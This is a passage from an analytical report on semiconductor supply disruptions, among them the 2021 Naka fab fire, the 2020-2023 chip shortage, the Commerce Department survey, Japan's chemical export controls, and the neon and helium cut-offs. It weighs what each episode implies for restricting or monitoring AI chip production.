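The timetable suggests that the line lost roughly 51 days of normal production, assuming no output for the first 29 days and a straight-line recovery between the later points. Renesas made a similar forecast in April. It expected to lose 23 billion yen of sales between April and June before any recovery measures, equal to about 1.8 months of the line's output, according to Renesas' *First Quarter of the Year Ended December 31, 2021 Conference Call* (2021). The actual loss for the quarter was 18.7 billion yen, as Renesas' *2Q 2021 Presentation* (2021) shows, and recovery measures reduced it to 12.6 billion. Renesas also expected to spend about 28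 billion yen on replacement machines and extra capacity, equal to more than two months of the line's sales.

N3 can't have made more car microcontrollers than Renesas sold, so its share of world supply was at most 30%, and by the shortfall rule the gap for the world's carmakers was at most 0.30 × 7.2 = 2.2 weeks of world use. That is less than the 2.4 to 3.2 weeks lost at Naka in 2011, but there was hardly any stock to cover it. The fire came during a worldwide chip shortage, and an earthquake in February had already stopped Naka for three days and forced Renesas to run down its stocks further, according to the Inquirer's *Japan car makers scramble to assess impact of Renesas auto chip-plant fire* (2021). In April Shibata said inventories at Renesas and its distributors were so low that customers used chips as soon as Renesas made them. Toyota was better placed than Honda or Nissan because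 it had made sure its suppliers held enough chips.

About three quarters of the wafers in the building survived the fire, and customers, mostly makers of car parts, did not expect deliveries to fall for about a month.

### A second source needs an empty slot

In 2011 the main obstacle to moving production was technical, because carmakers had approved particular chips from particular lines. Ten years later Renesas had partly solved that problem. It estimated that its other factories or outside foundries could technically make about two thirds of N3's products. TrendForce gave the same fraction and named TSMC as the foundry best able to help.

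Most of those factories were busy with other orders. TrendForce thought foundries would find it extremely difficult to free up capacity, and did not expect rival chipmakers such as STMicroelectronics to pick up the lost business either. Naka had itself been about to become a second source for Asahi Kasei Microdevices. After a fire destroyed production at one of that company's plants in October 2020, Renesas agreed to make some of its chips at Naka and had already delivered samples, according to Evertiq's *Renesas steps up and lends capacity to AKM after the fire*. Volume production was due to start as early as spring 2021.

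Renesas still found more room than the first reports suggested. Its own fabs had been running at around three quarters of capacity in the first quarter, measured by the wafers they started, though an average like that says little about whether the right line was free. For the products it could move, Renesas estimated at the end of March how much of the lost output it could make up:

| Length of the loss | At outside foundries | At Renesas's other factories |
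|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of N3 output | About 100% | 82% |
| 2 months of N3 output | Over 90% | 73% |

The percentages fall as the loss grows, as expected if the number of free slots is fixed. In April, Renesas raised the foundries' figure for a two-month loss to 98%.

None of this could help quickly, because a chip takes months to make at any factory. SemiMedia reported that Renesas's Saijo factory in western Japan would not ship its first substitutes until about 90 days after the fire. By then N3 was a week from full output. Shibata ruled out any substitute shipments in the short term and planned to make up the losses in the second half of the year.

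The second-quarter results fit that account. Recovery measures made up 6 billion of the 18.7 billion yen in lost sales, so *r* in the shortfall rule was at most 0.32, about half what the two-thirds figure would suggest. Even 0.32 overstates *r*, because the 6 billion includes chips that Renesas sold from stock and chips that it could finish once it had found missing materials.

The value of *r* also depends on whether the shortage being measured is Renesas's or the world's. If TSMC is already full, it can start a wafer for Renesas only by not starting one for another customer, so the world has no more chips than before. For world supply, only capacity that would otherwise have been idle counts as a replacement. A list of factories technically able to make a product therefore exaggerates how safe its supply is, most of all in a boom, when little capacity is idle.

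### Three stoppages at one site

The Naka factory stopped three times in ten years. The mildest stoppage, which was far shorter than the other two, followed the earthquake of 13 February 2021. Renesas closed the factory to check for damage and was back at full capacity on 21 February, according to Evertiq's *Renesas Naka facility is back to full operation*. The main loss was wafers that were in process at the time.

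| | Earthquake of 2011 | Fire of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Hundreds of machines damaged, on two lines | 23 machines affected, on one line |
| Outside workers | Up to 2,500 a day | Up to 1,600 a day |
| Mass production restarts on the 300 mm line | Day 87 | Day 29 |
| Full production capacity | Day 142 (planned) | Day 97 |
| Full shipments | Day 203 (expected) | About day 150 (expected) |

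The date for full capacity in 2011 comes from a plan that Evertiq (2011) reported that May. The shipment dates are not quite comparable, because the 2011 date includes chips from other factories and the 2021 date covers only N3.

Nearly all of the time saved in 2021, compared with 2011, came before the restart. The 2011 earthquake had damaged the building far more and cut off the electricity and gas. Trains were not running and there was no petrol, so getting equipment to the site was "a job in itself", a Renesas executive said in Design News' *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery* (2011). In 2021 the roads were open and helpers had only one building to clean.

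But once production restarted in 2021, reaching full capacity took 68 days, compared with 55 in the 2011 plan, even though the fire had affected far fewer machines. One likely reason is that engineers can often repair and realign machines shaken by an earthquake, while burned machines have to be replaced, and extra workers at the factory can't make the toolmaker build replacements faster.

### Stopping a factory and withholding its tools

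Stopping a fab would be the most direct way for an authority to restrict AI chips, but judging by Naka, the effect would not last. An undamaged fab can return to full capacity about a week after a stoppage, so an order to halt production works only for as long as the authority can enforce it. Damage to equipment reduces output for longer, but Naka lost only about seven weeks of output to the fire. By late July the line was producing at least 30% above its former capacity, because Renesas had installed faster machines and was trying to catch up.

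That recovery depended on toolmakers that wanted to help. If they had refused to supply new plating machines, N3 could have run at no more than about 57% of its old capacity until they relented or Renesas found another way to do the work. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment, such as those the United States applies to China, deliberately use this dependence. They can last for years because they do not require keeping a factory shut.

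Governments can also block a sale of tools more easily than they can speed one up. Japan's trade ministry called and emailed equipment makers at home and abroad on Renesas's behalf, but an official told Reuters, "We can't compel companies to act." Export law, by contrast, lets a government forbid a company under its authority from selling tools.

The Naka fire is an imperfect guide to a fire at a fab that makes AI chips. TrendForce thought that N3 used 90 to 40 nm processes, which are far from the leading edge, and Renesas could get most of the tools it needed within a few months. A leading-edge fab that lost ten EUV machines would probably have a much longer outage, because replacing them would take the equivalent of about a fifth of ASML's 2025 EUV shipments, and the fab would be competing for machines with every other fab trying to expand.

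Anyone restricting chipmaking tools also has to account for how many wafers each tool can process. Renesas returned to full output without replacing four of its 23 affected machines, because its new machines could process more wafers than the old ones. A quota of one new machine for each old one would have let N3 increase its capacity.

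## The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

The Naka fire worsened a shortage that had already begun and that no single accident had caused. Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain*. The consultancy AlixPartners raised its forecast of the loss from 3.9 million vehicles to 7.7 million, or $210 billion in sales, as reported in SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021).

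### How the shortage built up

Carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales slumped at the start of the pandemic. Demand for cars soon recovered, but people were also buying more electronics, and by the end of 2020 the carmakers were at the back of the queue for chips, Verdict reported.

Chipmakers had little spare capacity. Their fabs ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, a very high rate for plants that need regular maintenance, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. Equipment for making older kinds of chips had been hard to get even before 2020. The industry had never invested more than $115 billion in a year and was expected to invest close to $150 billion in 2021, but the first of the new capacity would not open until the second half of 2022. Storms in Texas, COVID-19 closures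 and factory fires also cut output.

Lead times for chips averaged 21.7 weeks in September 2021. They had grown for nine months in a row and were by far the longest since Susquehanna Financial Group began tracking them in 2017.

### Duplicate orders

Long waits inflate orders even when buyers are honest about their needs. A company that uses 100 chips a week and waits 12 weeks for delivery has 1,200 chips on order at any time. If the wait grows to 22 weeks, it needs 2,200 on order to keep receiving 100 a week. If it orders the extra 1,000 chips over nine months, its suppliers see orders rise by about a quarter during that period, although the company uses no more chips than before.

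Buyers who fear running out may also place the same order with two suppliers and plan to cancel one. If all buyers are the same size and one in four does this, total orders rise by another quarter, to about 57% above actual use. When waits shorten, both effects reverse, and orders can fall below use.

TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in March 2021 that customers were "double booking" because of the pandemic and US-China trade tensions (Taipei Times, 2021). His example was 28 nm chips, which went mostly into vehicles. They were in severely short supply, but Liu said the world had more capacity to make them than the market needed.

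TSMC later compared the chips it had shipped with the phones, games consoles and other products that its customers had sold. It had shipped more chips than those products accounted for, and Mark Liu concluded that some people were "definitely accumulating chips", Just Auto reported. TSMC then redirected chips to the customers it thought really needed them.

This was a rough material balance, a check that compares inputs, outputs and stocks:

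growth in stocks = chips received − chips in products sold

It suggested that stocks of chips were growing, but did not show where they were. Mark Liu said the chips were "who-knows-where in the supply chain". Several companies stood between TSMC and a carmaker, and when carmakers blamed TSMC for the shortage, he told them, "You are my customer's customer's customer." TSMC had an interest in saying that stocks were growing, because this moved the blame from chipmakers to buyers.

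### Which chips ran short

When the Commerce Department surveyed the industry in late 2021, it found the worst shortages in three groups of chips.

| Type of chip | Typical uses | Examples of process generations in short supply |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | Cars, medical devices | 40, 90, 150, 180 and 250 nm |
| Analog chips | Power management, image sensors, radio | 40, 130, 160, 180 and 800 nm |
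| Optoelectronics | Sensors, switches | 65, 110 and 180 nm |

None of these is close to the leading-edge processes that produce the logic dies of AI chips. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) reported that memory chips were in sufficient supply, and the department's results do not mention data-centre AI chips. AI chips were therefore probably not among the main shortages of 2021, though they did become scarce in 2023.

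The shortage overlapped with the needs of AI hardware in the parts around the chip. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo listed substrates among the components in short supply. AI chips also need substrates, and the servers that house them contain many ordinary components.

### Why a cheap chip can stop a car

Some basic chips sell for about six cents, but a carmaker can't finish a $27,000 car without them. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) models the difference between a part becoming more expensive and becoming unavailable.

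In the long run, buyers can change suppliers, prices can adjust and workers can change jobs. If chipmaking becomes 5% less productive, the economy has to spend about 5% more to get the same chips. In a $500 billion chip market, that costs $25 billion. The loss depends on how much buyers spend on the part, so it is small for a cheap part.

In the short run, producers are stuck with their suppliers and their recipes, and a supplier that runs short gives all its customers the same percentage less. Each producer can then make only

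output = normal output × the smallest value, over all inputs, of (amount received ÷ normal amount)

The same kind of rule limited the Naka line to the capacity of its scarcest machines. A carmaker that receives 95% of its usual microcontrollers makes 95% of its usual cars, however many engines and seats it has. Elliott and Jackson repeat the calculation at each step down the chain until the numbers settle. They prove that the total loss can be no larger than

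(1 − λ) × *V*

where λ is the fraction of the normal supply that remains and *V* is the value of all the final goods that use the input, directly or indirectly. They put *V* at about $5 trillion for chips. A 5% shortage then costs up to 0.05 × $5 trillion = $250 billion, ten times the long-run figure.

The loss reaches this limit if the shortage hits every supplier of the input and every producer of the good needs that input. It is smaller if some producers have an unaffected second supplier, or if a competing design doesn't use the input.

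AlixPartners' $210 billion estimate is much closer to the model's short-run figure than to its long-run figure. This does not confirm the model, because the estimate covers only carmakers and measures lost sales against a forecast. The model's short run is also an extreme case. TSMC did not ration its customers equally, and scarce chips go to more valuable products as prices and deliveries adjust. Elliott and Jackson call this period of adjustment the medium run and show that the loss can then fall anywhere between the two extremes. They also cite research on actual disruptions in which firms could hardly substitute one input for another within a quarter, but could do so to a limited extent within a year.

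The model implies that a country can put the most pressure on another by stopping a low-value industry at home that feeds high-value production abroad. Elliott and Jackson's example is China's production of rare-earth metals and magnets. A cheap, widely used part is a poor choice for controlling AI chips, however, because withholding a common microcontroller might stop AI servers but would also stop cars and medical devices.

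### The Commerce Department's survey

Raimondo's staff spent months in 2021 trying to find out how companies were allocating their chips. They held meetings between industries, which did little to make the supply chain more transparent, according to Bloomberg. On 24 September the department published a voluntary questionnaire for chipmakers, their suppliers and their customers anywhere in the world, with answers due by 8 November.

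The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) contains questions on 13 topics for producers and distributors and 13 for buyers.

Producers were to give their annual sales by process generation since 2019. For the products with the largest backlogs, the form also asked for:

- the past month's sales and the places where the chips were made and packaged
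- the three largest customers and the share of sales that went to each
- lead times in 2019 and in 2021, for each stage of production
- stocks of incoming materials, unfinished chips and finished chips

Buyers were asked to name the chips they found hardest to get. They were also asked to report what they bought in 2019 and 2021, what they had in stock, how much they would buy over the next six months if supply were unlimited, and how much they expected to get.

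This was a good design for accounting. It asked for the location of production, which might have exposed a shared factory such as Naka. It also covered both sides of a sale, so officials could have compared a chipmaker's reported sales to a large customer with that customer's reported purchases. But the comparison required customers' names, the information chipmakers most wanted to keep secret.

TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data". Apple alone made up a quarter of TSMC's sales. Taiwan's economy ministry said chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. An opposition leader asked whether TSMC could stay competitive if it told the United States everything, and an investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop the company from giving customers' names to foreign governments.

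South Korea's trade ministry objected to the scope of the request. A person briefed on the matter told Lee and Yang that a leak of all the data would make it easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another. Memory makers thought they had the most to lose because they sell one design for many devices, so competitors and customers can easily compare their prices and inventories. An analyst said that giving the United States information about Chinese customers could create geopolitical risks. The Japan Times (2021) reported that South Korea's finance ministry said the day before the deadline that the country's companies were preparing a "voluntary submission".

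Raimondo called the heads of all the major chip producers and repeatedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force companies to answer. They answered, but TSMC and Samsung left out customer information. Samsung cited its contracts and said it had consulted the department first. The Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor described its customers only by industry. ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, left most columns of its public form blank but attached a data sheet that the public could not open, so it may have told the department more.

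### What the results measured

More than 150 companies responded, including nearly all the major chip producers. The department published its findings in January 2022. The median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' supply in 2021. Median demand was as much as 17% higher than in 2019, and most fabs were running at or above 90% of capacity. Respondents named a lack of fab capacity as the main bottleneck and expected the shortage to last at least another six months.

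The fall in stocks is the most useful finding. A stoppage of two or three weeks at a foreign chip plant would not have harmed an American factory with 40 days of stock, but would soon have stopped one with three to five days. Higher demand alone could have used up those stocks. If demand rose by 17% and supply did not rise at all, buyers would run down their stocks from 40 days to 5 in about seven months. Supply did rise, though not enough, so the fall would have taken longer.

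The U.S. Department of Commerce's figures for stocks and demand cover only the chips that buyers had identified as a problem. The department's fuller account makes this clear, but its press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, applies the 17% increase in demand to semiconductors in general. Raimondo's statement put the increase at up to 20%. The increase may also be partly inflated, because buyers were asked how much they would purchase with unlimited supply and could have included chips they wanted to stockpile. The department's chart of fab utilisation came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, so at least some of the evidence on capacity was available without a survey.

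The press release presented the results as confirming that Congress urgently needed to pass a bill with $52 billion for domestic chipmaking. Leopold (2022), in the EE Times article *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data*, argued that the data confirmed supply chains were in trouble but did not by themselves show that Congress had to approve the money immediately. The process generations on the department's list support that objection, because new fabs for advanced chips would not have relieved a shortage of 180 nm microcontrollers.

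The survey was least successful at showing where the chips were going and whether anyone was hoarding them, which Raimondo had asked on the day of the deadline. In January she said it had found no evidence of hoarding (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). TSMC had concluded the opposite from its own shipment records. Both could be right about the companies they looked at, since a buyer with a full warehouse had little reason to say so or to list those chips as hard to get. The department had asked for customer data that could have tested TSMC's claim, but TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had withheld it.

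Raimondo also said that "in a few instances" the department "didn't really get what we needed" from companies. She said her staff would go back to those companies one by one, but she would not name them.

### Monitoring after the shortage

After the survey, the United States had an Early Alert System, set up during the pandemic, which it used to watch for COVID-19 closures at important chip plants around the world, with help from the State Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The follow-up plans that the Commerce Department published with the survey results did not include a permanent reporting requirement. Shepardson noted that the government could compel foreign chipmakers with American operations to answer detailed questions, but it did not use that power. By 2026 it was also collecting supply data as a condition of export licences. For example, it requires evidence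 on manufacturing capacity for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 requires the European Commission to track warning signs such as supply bottlenecks, and member states to identify the companies on which many others depend. Companies can refuse to answer the Commission's questions unless the member states' governments have declared a semiconductor crisis by qualified majority. They can do so only when a shortage is severe enough to seriously harm critical sectors such as health, energy or defence.

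By then it's late to start counting. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The table compares the 2023 rules with the proposal, using the analysis in Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026). The 2023 rules remain in force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on new ones.

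| Stage | Chips Act of 2023 | Proposed Chips Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times | Voluntary requests | Voluntary requests, plus a data platform that certain EU-approved projects must join |
| Alert | Consultation with governments and industry | Compulsory requests |
| Declared crisis | Compulsory requests | Compulsory requests |

The platform would be an industry-run model of the supply chain, built from companies' data, that could provide early warnings and stress tests. It would share only aggregated information that is not commercially sensitive. Companies that join would not have to answer the Commission's individual requests. This exemption could encourage them to join, but it would also limit what officials learn about any one company.

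Fines for incomplete or misleading answers would go up to €300,000. A company that refused to put an urgent order first during a crisis could pay up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day it refused, or up to about €410,000 a day for a company with €10 billion in annual sales. A large chipmaker might well accept the smaller fine for withholding data to protect its customer list.

Neither version is well suited to counting AI chips. The crisis requests cover production capabilities, capacities and current disruptions, but do not specifically mention customers. The EU also makes less than 10% of the world's chips and almost none of the most advanced ones, so most of the relevant fabs are outside its reach, although the lithography company ASML is within it.

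European officials could still get customer data indirectly. Under the 2023 Act, a company in the EU has to tell the Commission when a foreign government requests information about its chip business, and the Commission can then ask for similar information. The proposal would also require the company to hand over the request and its answer. If the United States repeated its 2021 survey and a European chipmaker named its customers, the Commission would get the names too.

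## Cut-offs of process materials in 2019, 2022 and 2026

Fabs use up gases and chemicals every day, and running out of a single one can stop a production line. The 2011 losses of wafers and packaging resin did limited damage because engineers soon restarted the plants. Three later cut-offs had political causes, so nobody could estimate when they would end. Japan restricted exports of three chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Russia's invasion of Ukraine stopped about half of the world's supply of purified neon in 2022, and war cut off Qatar's helium in 2026. No major chipmaker reported shutting a factory because of any of the three.

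### Japan's export licences

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan disputed the ruling, and on 1 July 2019 its trade ministry announced tighter controls on three chemicals. The ministry said it aimed to enforce export law properly, but South Korea saw the move as retaliation. Exporters had been able to ship many orders under one bulk licence, but SEMI told its members that individual licences were now required.

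Photoresist is the light-sensitive liquid that coats a wafer so that a lithography machine can print a pattern on it. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans wafers. Fluorinated polyimide goes mainly into flexible displays, so it mattered less to chipmakers. The table combines world shares from The Heritage Foundation (2019), South Korean import figures for 2018, and results from *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024).

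| Chemical | Japan's share of world supply | Japan's share of South Korean imports | Effect on Japanese exports to South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 92% | 93% | No large fall |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 70% | 42% | Large fall |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | About 85% | No large fall |

Trade fell sharply only in the chemical for which South Korea relied least on Japan. One reason is that Japan held back photoresist only briefly. It approved the first shipment in early August, about five weeks after the rules took effect. In December it allowed bulk licences again, each covering three years' supply, but kept the restrictions on the other two chemicals (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). By the shortfall rule, a five-week pause in 93% of the supply leaves a gap of 0.93 × 5 = 4.7 weeks of South Korean use. Press reports at the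 time put chipmakers' stocks at one to three months.

Hydrogen fluoride was also easier to replace. More than half of South Korea's imports already came from other countries, and Korean companies such as Soulbrain expanded production of the very pure grades that fabs need.

In 2018 South Korea spent about $366 million on Japanese photoresist and hydrogen fluoride and exported about $127 billion worth of chips. In Elliott and Jackson's model, this combination of cheap input and valuable output is dangerous. South Korea's chip exports fell by about a quarter in 2019, but memory prices had started to drop in late 2018, months before the controls, and neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported stopping a production line for lack of chemicals.

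*Two Years After Japan's Trade War, South Korea's Material Industry is Thriving*, an article in the newsletter Blue Roof Politics, claimed that Korean suppliers had easily replaced the Japanese imports. That is plausible for hydrogen fluoride, but it can't be right for photoresist if Japanese photoresist exports never fell much.

The dispute ended in March 2023, when South Korea proposed paying the forced labourers through a Korean foundation, though the court rulings that had started the dispute still stood. Japan lifted the controls on all three chemicals, and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization. In July Japan put South Korea back on its list of trusted trading partners, from which it had removed the country in August 2019.

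### What Japan gave up

A supplier that cuts off a buyer can cause a shortage for about as long as

replacement time − stock cover

Suppose a buyer needs 24 months to bring a new supplier into use and has three months of stock. A sudden embargo would leave it short for 21 months. If the supplier instead announces restrictions but keeps shipping for a year, the buyer can spend that year developing a replacement, and an embargo at the end of it would leave the buyer short for only nine months. The buyer could shorten that further by adding to its stocks.

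Japan's handling of photoresist was close to the second course. The controls gave South Korean buyers a reason to look for other suppliers, and they had time to do so because the licences let them keep buying from Japan. In January 2020 the American company DuPont announced plans to make photoresist for EUV lithography in South Korea. Japan did cut the supply of hydrogen fluoride, and its producers lost sales to a large customer that then learned to do without them.

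Japan probably kept most of its power over the supply of the most advanced photoresist, the type used in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In 2019 three Japanese companies (Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical) controlled roughly 90% of the market for it, according to The Japan Times (2019). The dispute is weak evidence about what an embargo on EUV photoresist would do, because Japan never imposed one.

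### Neon from Ukraine

The lasers in older lithography machines use a gas mixture that is almost entirely neon. Producers collect crude neon at large air-separation plants, many of them attached to steelworks, and other companies purify it. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used. Both had stopped by March 2022.

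Neon prices rose several-fold after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, as they had after it annexed Crimea in 2014. In response to the 2014 shock, laser makers had developed ways to use less neon and recycle it, and chipmakers had found other suppliers and increased their stocks, in some cases to several months' worth. The South Korean steelmaker POSCO had started making neon in January 2022, weeks before the invasion. By October, SK Hynix was buying about 40% of its neon in South Korea and planned to buy all of it there by 2024.

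The lasers can't use another gas in place of neon, and chipmaking takes most of the world's purified supply, so there were few other users to outbid. New producers and lower consumption had to make up the shortfall. That seems to have been enough, since no large chipmaker reported a stoppage. But the shortfall was easier to cover because demand for phones and PCs slumped in the second half of 2022, which led chipmakers to cut production.

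A leading-edge fab needs neon even though EUV machines do not use neon lasers, because it prints many of a chip's coarser layers on older machines that do.

### Helium from Qatar

Helium comes out of the ground mixed with natural gas, and gas companies separate it during processing. Qatar does this at Ras Laffan, the world's largest plant for liquefied natural gas (LNG). Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

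Qatar's state gas company halted production at Ras Laffan on 2 March 2026 because of Iranian drone attacks. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reported that strikes later that month caused further damage, which the company expected would take years to repair and would cut its annual helium exports by 14%. The larger problem was the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only way out by sea. The consultant Phil Kornbluth explained in Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium* that if tankers can't leave, the LNG storage tanks fill up and even undamaged units have to shut down.

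Fabs use helium mainly in etching, which removes material to form the transistors and can happen hundreds of times per wafer. Etching is sensitive to temperature, so machines blow helium across the back of the wafer to carry heat away. Other gases cool the wafer less well, so fabs would process fewer wafers an hour. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), a physicist says neon might work but could cost 10,000 times as much as helium.

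Estimates of how much helium chipmakers had in stock varied widely. Insulated containers keep helium liquid for only 35 to 48 days before it warms up and escapes. Chipmakers can therefore keep only about six weeks' supply, a former gas executive said in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026). A Taiwanese economist in the same article thought they had enough for several months. Both could be right if some of the stock was compressed gas, which leaks at most 1% a month, or if the economist was counting deliveries on the way. Samsung and SK Hynix would not say how much they had.

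### The warnings and the forecast

South Korea bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar. Taiwan was even more exposed, getting nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). In March, Kornbluth compared the coming shortage to a tsunami still far out at sea. Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* warned of "meaningful constraints" on chipmaking worldwide if the disruption lasted through the summer.

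On 31 March the analyst Dan Hutcheson predicted the opposite, calling the likely effect on chip sales a "nothing burger" in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (2026). He looked at nine earlier disasters in the industry, one of which took out half the world's capacity for a packaging material. Chip sales in the following year were, on average, slightly above their five-year moving average. The number of chips sold was also about half a percent above its average, so higher prices were not hiding a drop in output. Hutcheson credited the industry's supply managers for this.

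Nine cases is a small sample, and Hutcheson conceded that the small increases could be noise. One bad case can also go unnoticed in an average with eight harmless ones. The average is also a poor guide to an outage longer than the ones it includes, and the war in the Gulf made a longer outage likely.

The outage turned out to be long. In mid-June QatarEnergy thought it could have its undamaged units at full output within a month, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). But on 7 July a Qatari tanker was hit in the strait, and no Qatari LNG shipment got through after that until the end of the month, according to The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026). Exports were still severely disrupted in October, while Gulf oil shipments were recovering, according to Cyprus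 Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026).

### What happened to the factories

Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, reports that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad production disruptions by the end of July. There may have been smaller losses, but nobody has published a measured fall in chip output caused by a lack of helium.

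The later evidence is less direct. Linde, the largest industrial gas company, increased its sales to electronics customers by 15% in the third quarter, according to Trend's *Industriegase-Konzerne profitieren vom KI-Boom* (2026). Some of that may be higher prices, and Linde sells many gases besides helium, but a collapse in chipmaking would have visibly reduced these sales. In November an American chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plants shutting down. One of the three suppliers of Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, had restricted its deliveries to the company.

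Stocks alone can't explain this. About 21 weeks passed between the shutdown and the end of July, and helium already at sea probably covered the first four. Over the other 17 weeks, South Korea would have lost supplies equal to 0.65 × 17 = 11 weeks of normal use, and Taiwan 0.88 × 17 = 15 weeks. If both had six weeks in store, other suppliers must have replaced at least 46% of the missing helium in South Korea and 60% in Taiwan. Larger stocks would lower those figures, but without new supplies even three months of stock would have run out by early November.

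Much of the replacement came from the United States, which by mid-July was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for all three countries, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). That was quick for an industry that takes months to approve helium from a new supplier.

### Who went without

World production did not rise enough to replace Qatar's, so other users must have received less. Kornbluth estimated a shortage of about 15% by subtracting an existing 15% surplus from the 30% loss of capacity. Edison's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* gives annual supply before the war as 184 million cubic metres and demand as 170 million. Without Qatar's 63 million, supply drops to 121 million, 29% less than demand. The estimates probably differ because Kornbluth counted spare capacity that other producers could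 bring into use.

Chipmaking uses about 21% of the world's helium supply, according to TechInsights' *Electronic Gases Market to Reach $6.81B in 2026* (2026), or roughly 39 million cubic metres. Even on the worse estimate of lost supply, the remaining helium was three times what chipmakers needed. Whether chipmakers got enough depends on how suppliers shared it out.

| Share of normal helium received | World 15% short | World 29% short |
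|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if suppliers cut all customers equally | 85% | 71% |
| Chipmakers, if they come first | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone else, if chipmakers come first | 81% | 63% |

ChemAnalyst's *Helium Supplies Tighten, Forcing Prioritization Toward Critical Industries* reports that by late March at least half of the leading helium suppliers were rationing, and that they favoured chipmaking and medicine over uses such as balloons. Kornbluth had expected chipmakers to get priority, even as he warned of severe disruption. The most alarming forecasts assumed that a world helium shortage would mean a shortage for fabs.

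Chipmakers can also outbid hospitals and university laboratories for helium, because it accounts for less than 1% of the cost of a processed wafer. Spot prices doubled in March, although the spot market is only about 2% of sales in normal times. Most buyers have long contracts, and those prices rose later. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). A 30% increase adds less than 0.3% to the cost of a processed wafer.

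In October the United States added helium to its list of critical materials. An Energy Department official said helium "could be a single point of failure" (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). The Qatari supply has not been a single point of failure for chipmaking so far, because other sources and other users' helium filled the gap. A second large loss could change that, because Asian fabs now depend heavily on American helium.

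### Why concentration gave little leverage

If an authority restricted the world's helium to limit AI chips, it would take helium from balloons, laboratories and then phones before it reduced the supply of AI chips by much. Chipmaking uses about 21% of the world's helium. Even if AI chips take as much as a fifth of that, they need only about 4% of world supply, and the companies that need it can pay more than almost anyone else. In a severe shortage chipmakers would also have to choose which products to make, and an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected them to favour high-margin AI chips over consumer parts.

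An embargo on one country avoids that problem, but the country can replace a lost supplier by buying from another, directly or through a trader, because purified helium is the same gas whether it comes from Qatar or Texas. The embargo therefore works only if the other main producers join in. In 2026 they restricted exports for their own reasons. Russia imposed temporary controls in April to protect its domestic supply, and China stopped exports on 10 July, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026). The same events gave the United States more potential leverage over Asian chipmakers than it had in February, though nearly all of those chipmakers are in allied or friendly countries.

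Recycling would weaken any helium embargo over time, because the embargo would give the target a reason to install the pipes needed to catch used gas. Most fabs vent their helium because it has been too cheap to be worth catching, but several Chinese companies are developing systems that can recover up to 98% of the gas they process. If a fab caught half of its used helium and recovered 98% of that, it would need only 51% as much fresh gas, and a six-week stock would last almost 12 weeks. If it caught 90%, the same stock would last about a year.

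EUV photoresist is a stronger candidate. It has hardly any use outside advanced chipmaking, Japanese companies dominate the market, and Japan's government has shown that it can require a licence for each shipment. Fabs can't recycle it, and it spoils within months, so they can't build up years of stock. Its weakness is that only a small share goes into AI chips, so a limit would hit phones and PCs as hard as AI chips unless inspectors could see what each fab was making.

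### Purchases as a sign of a secret fab

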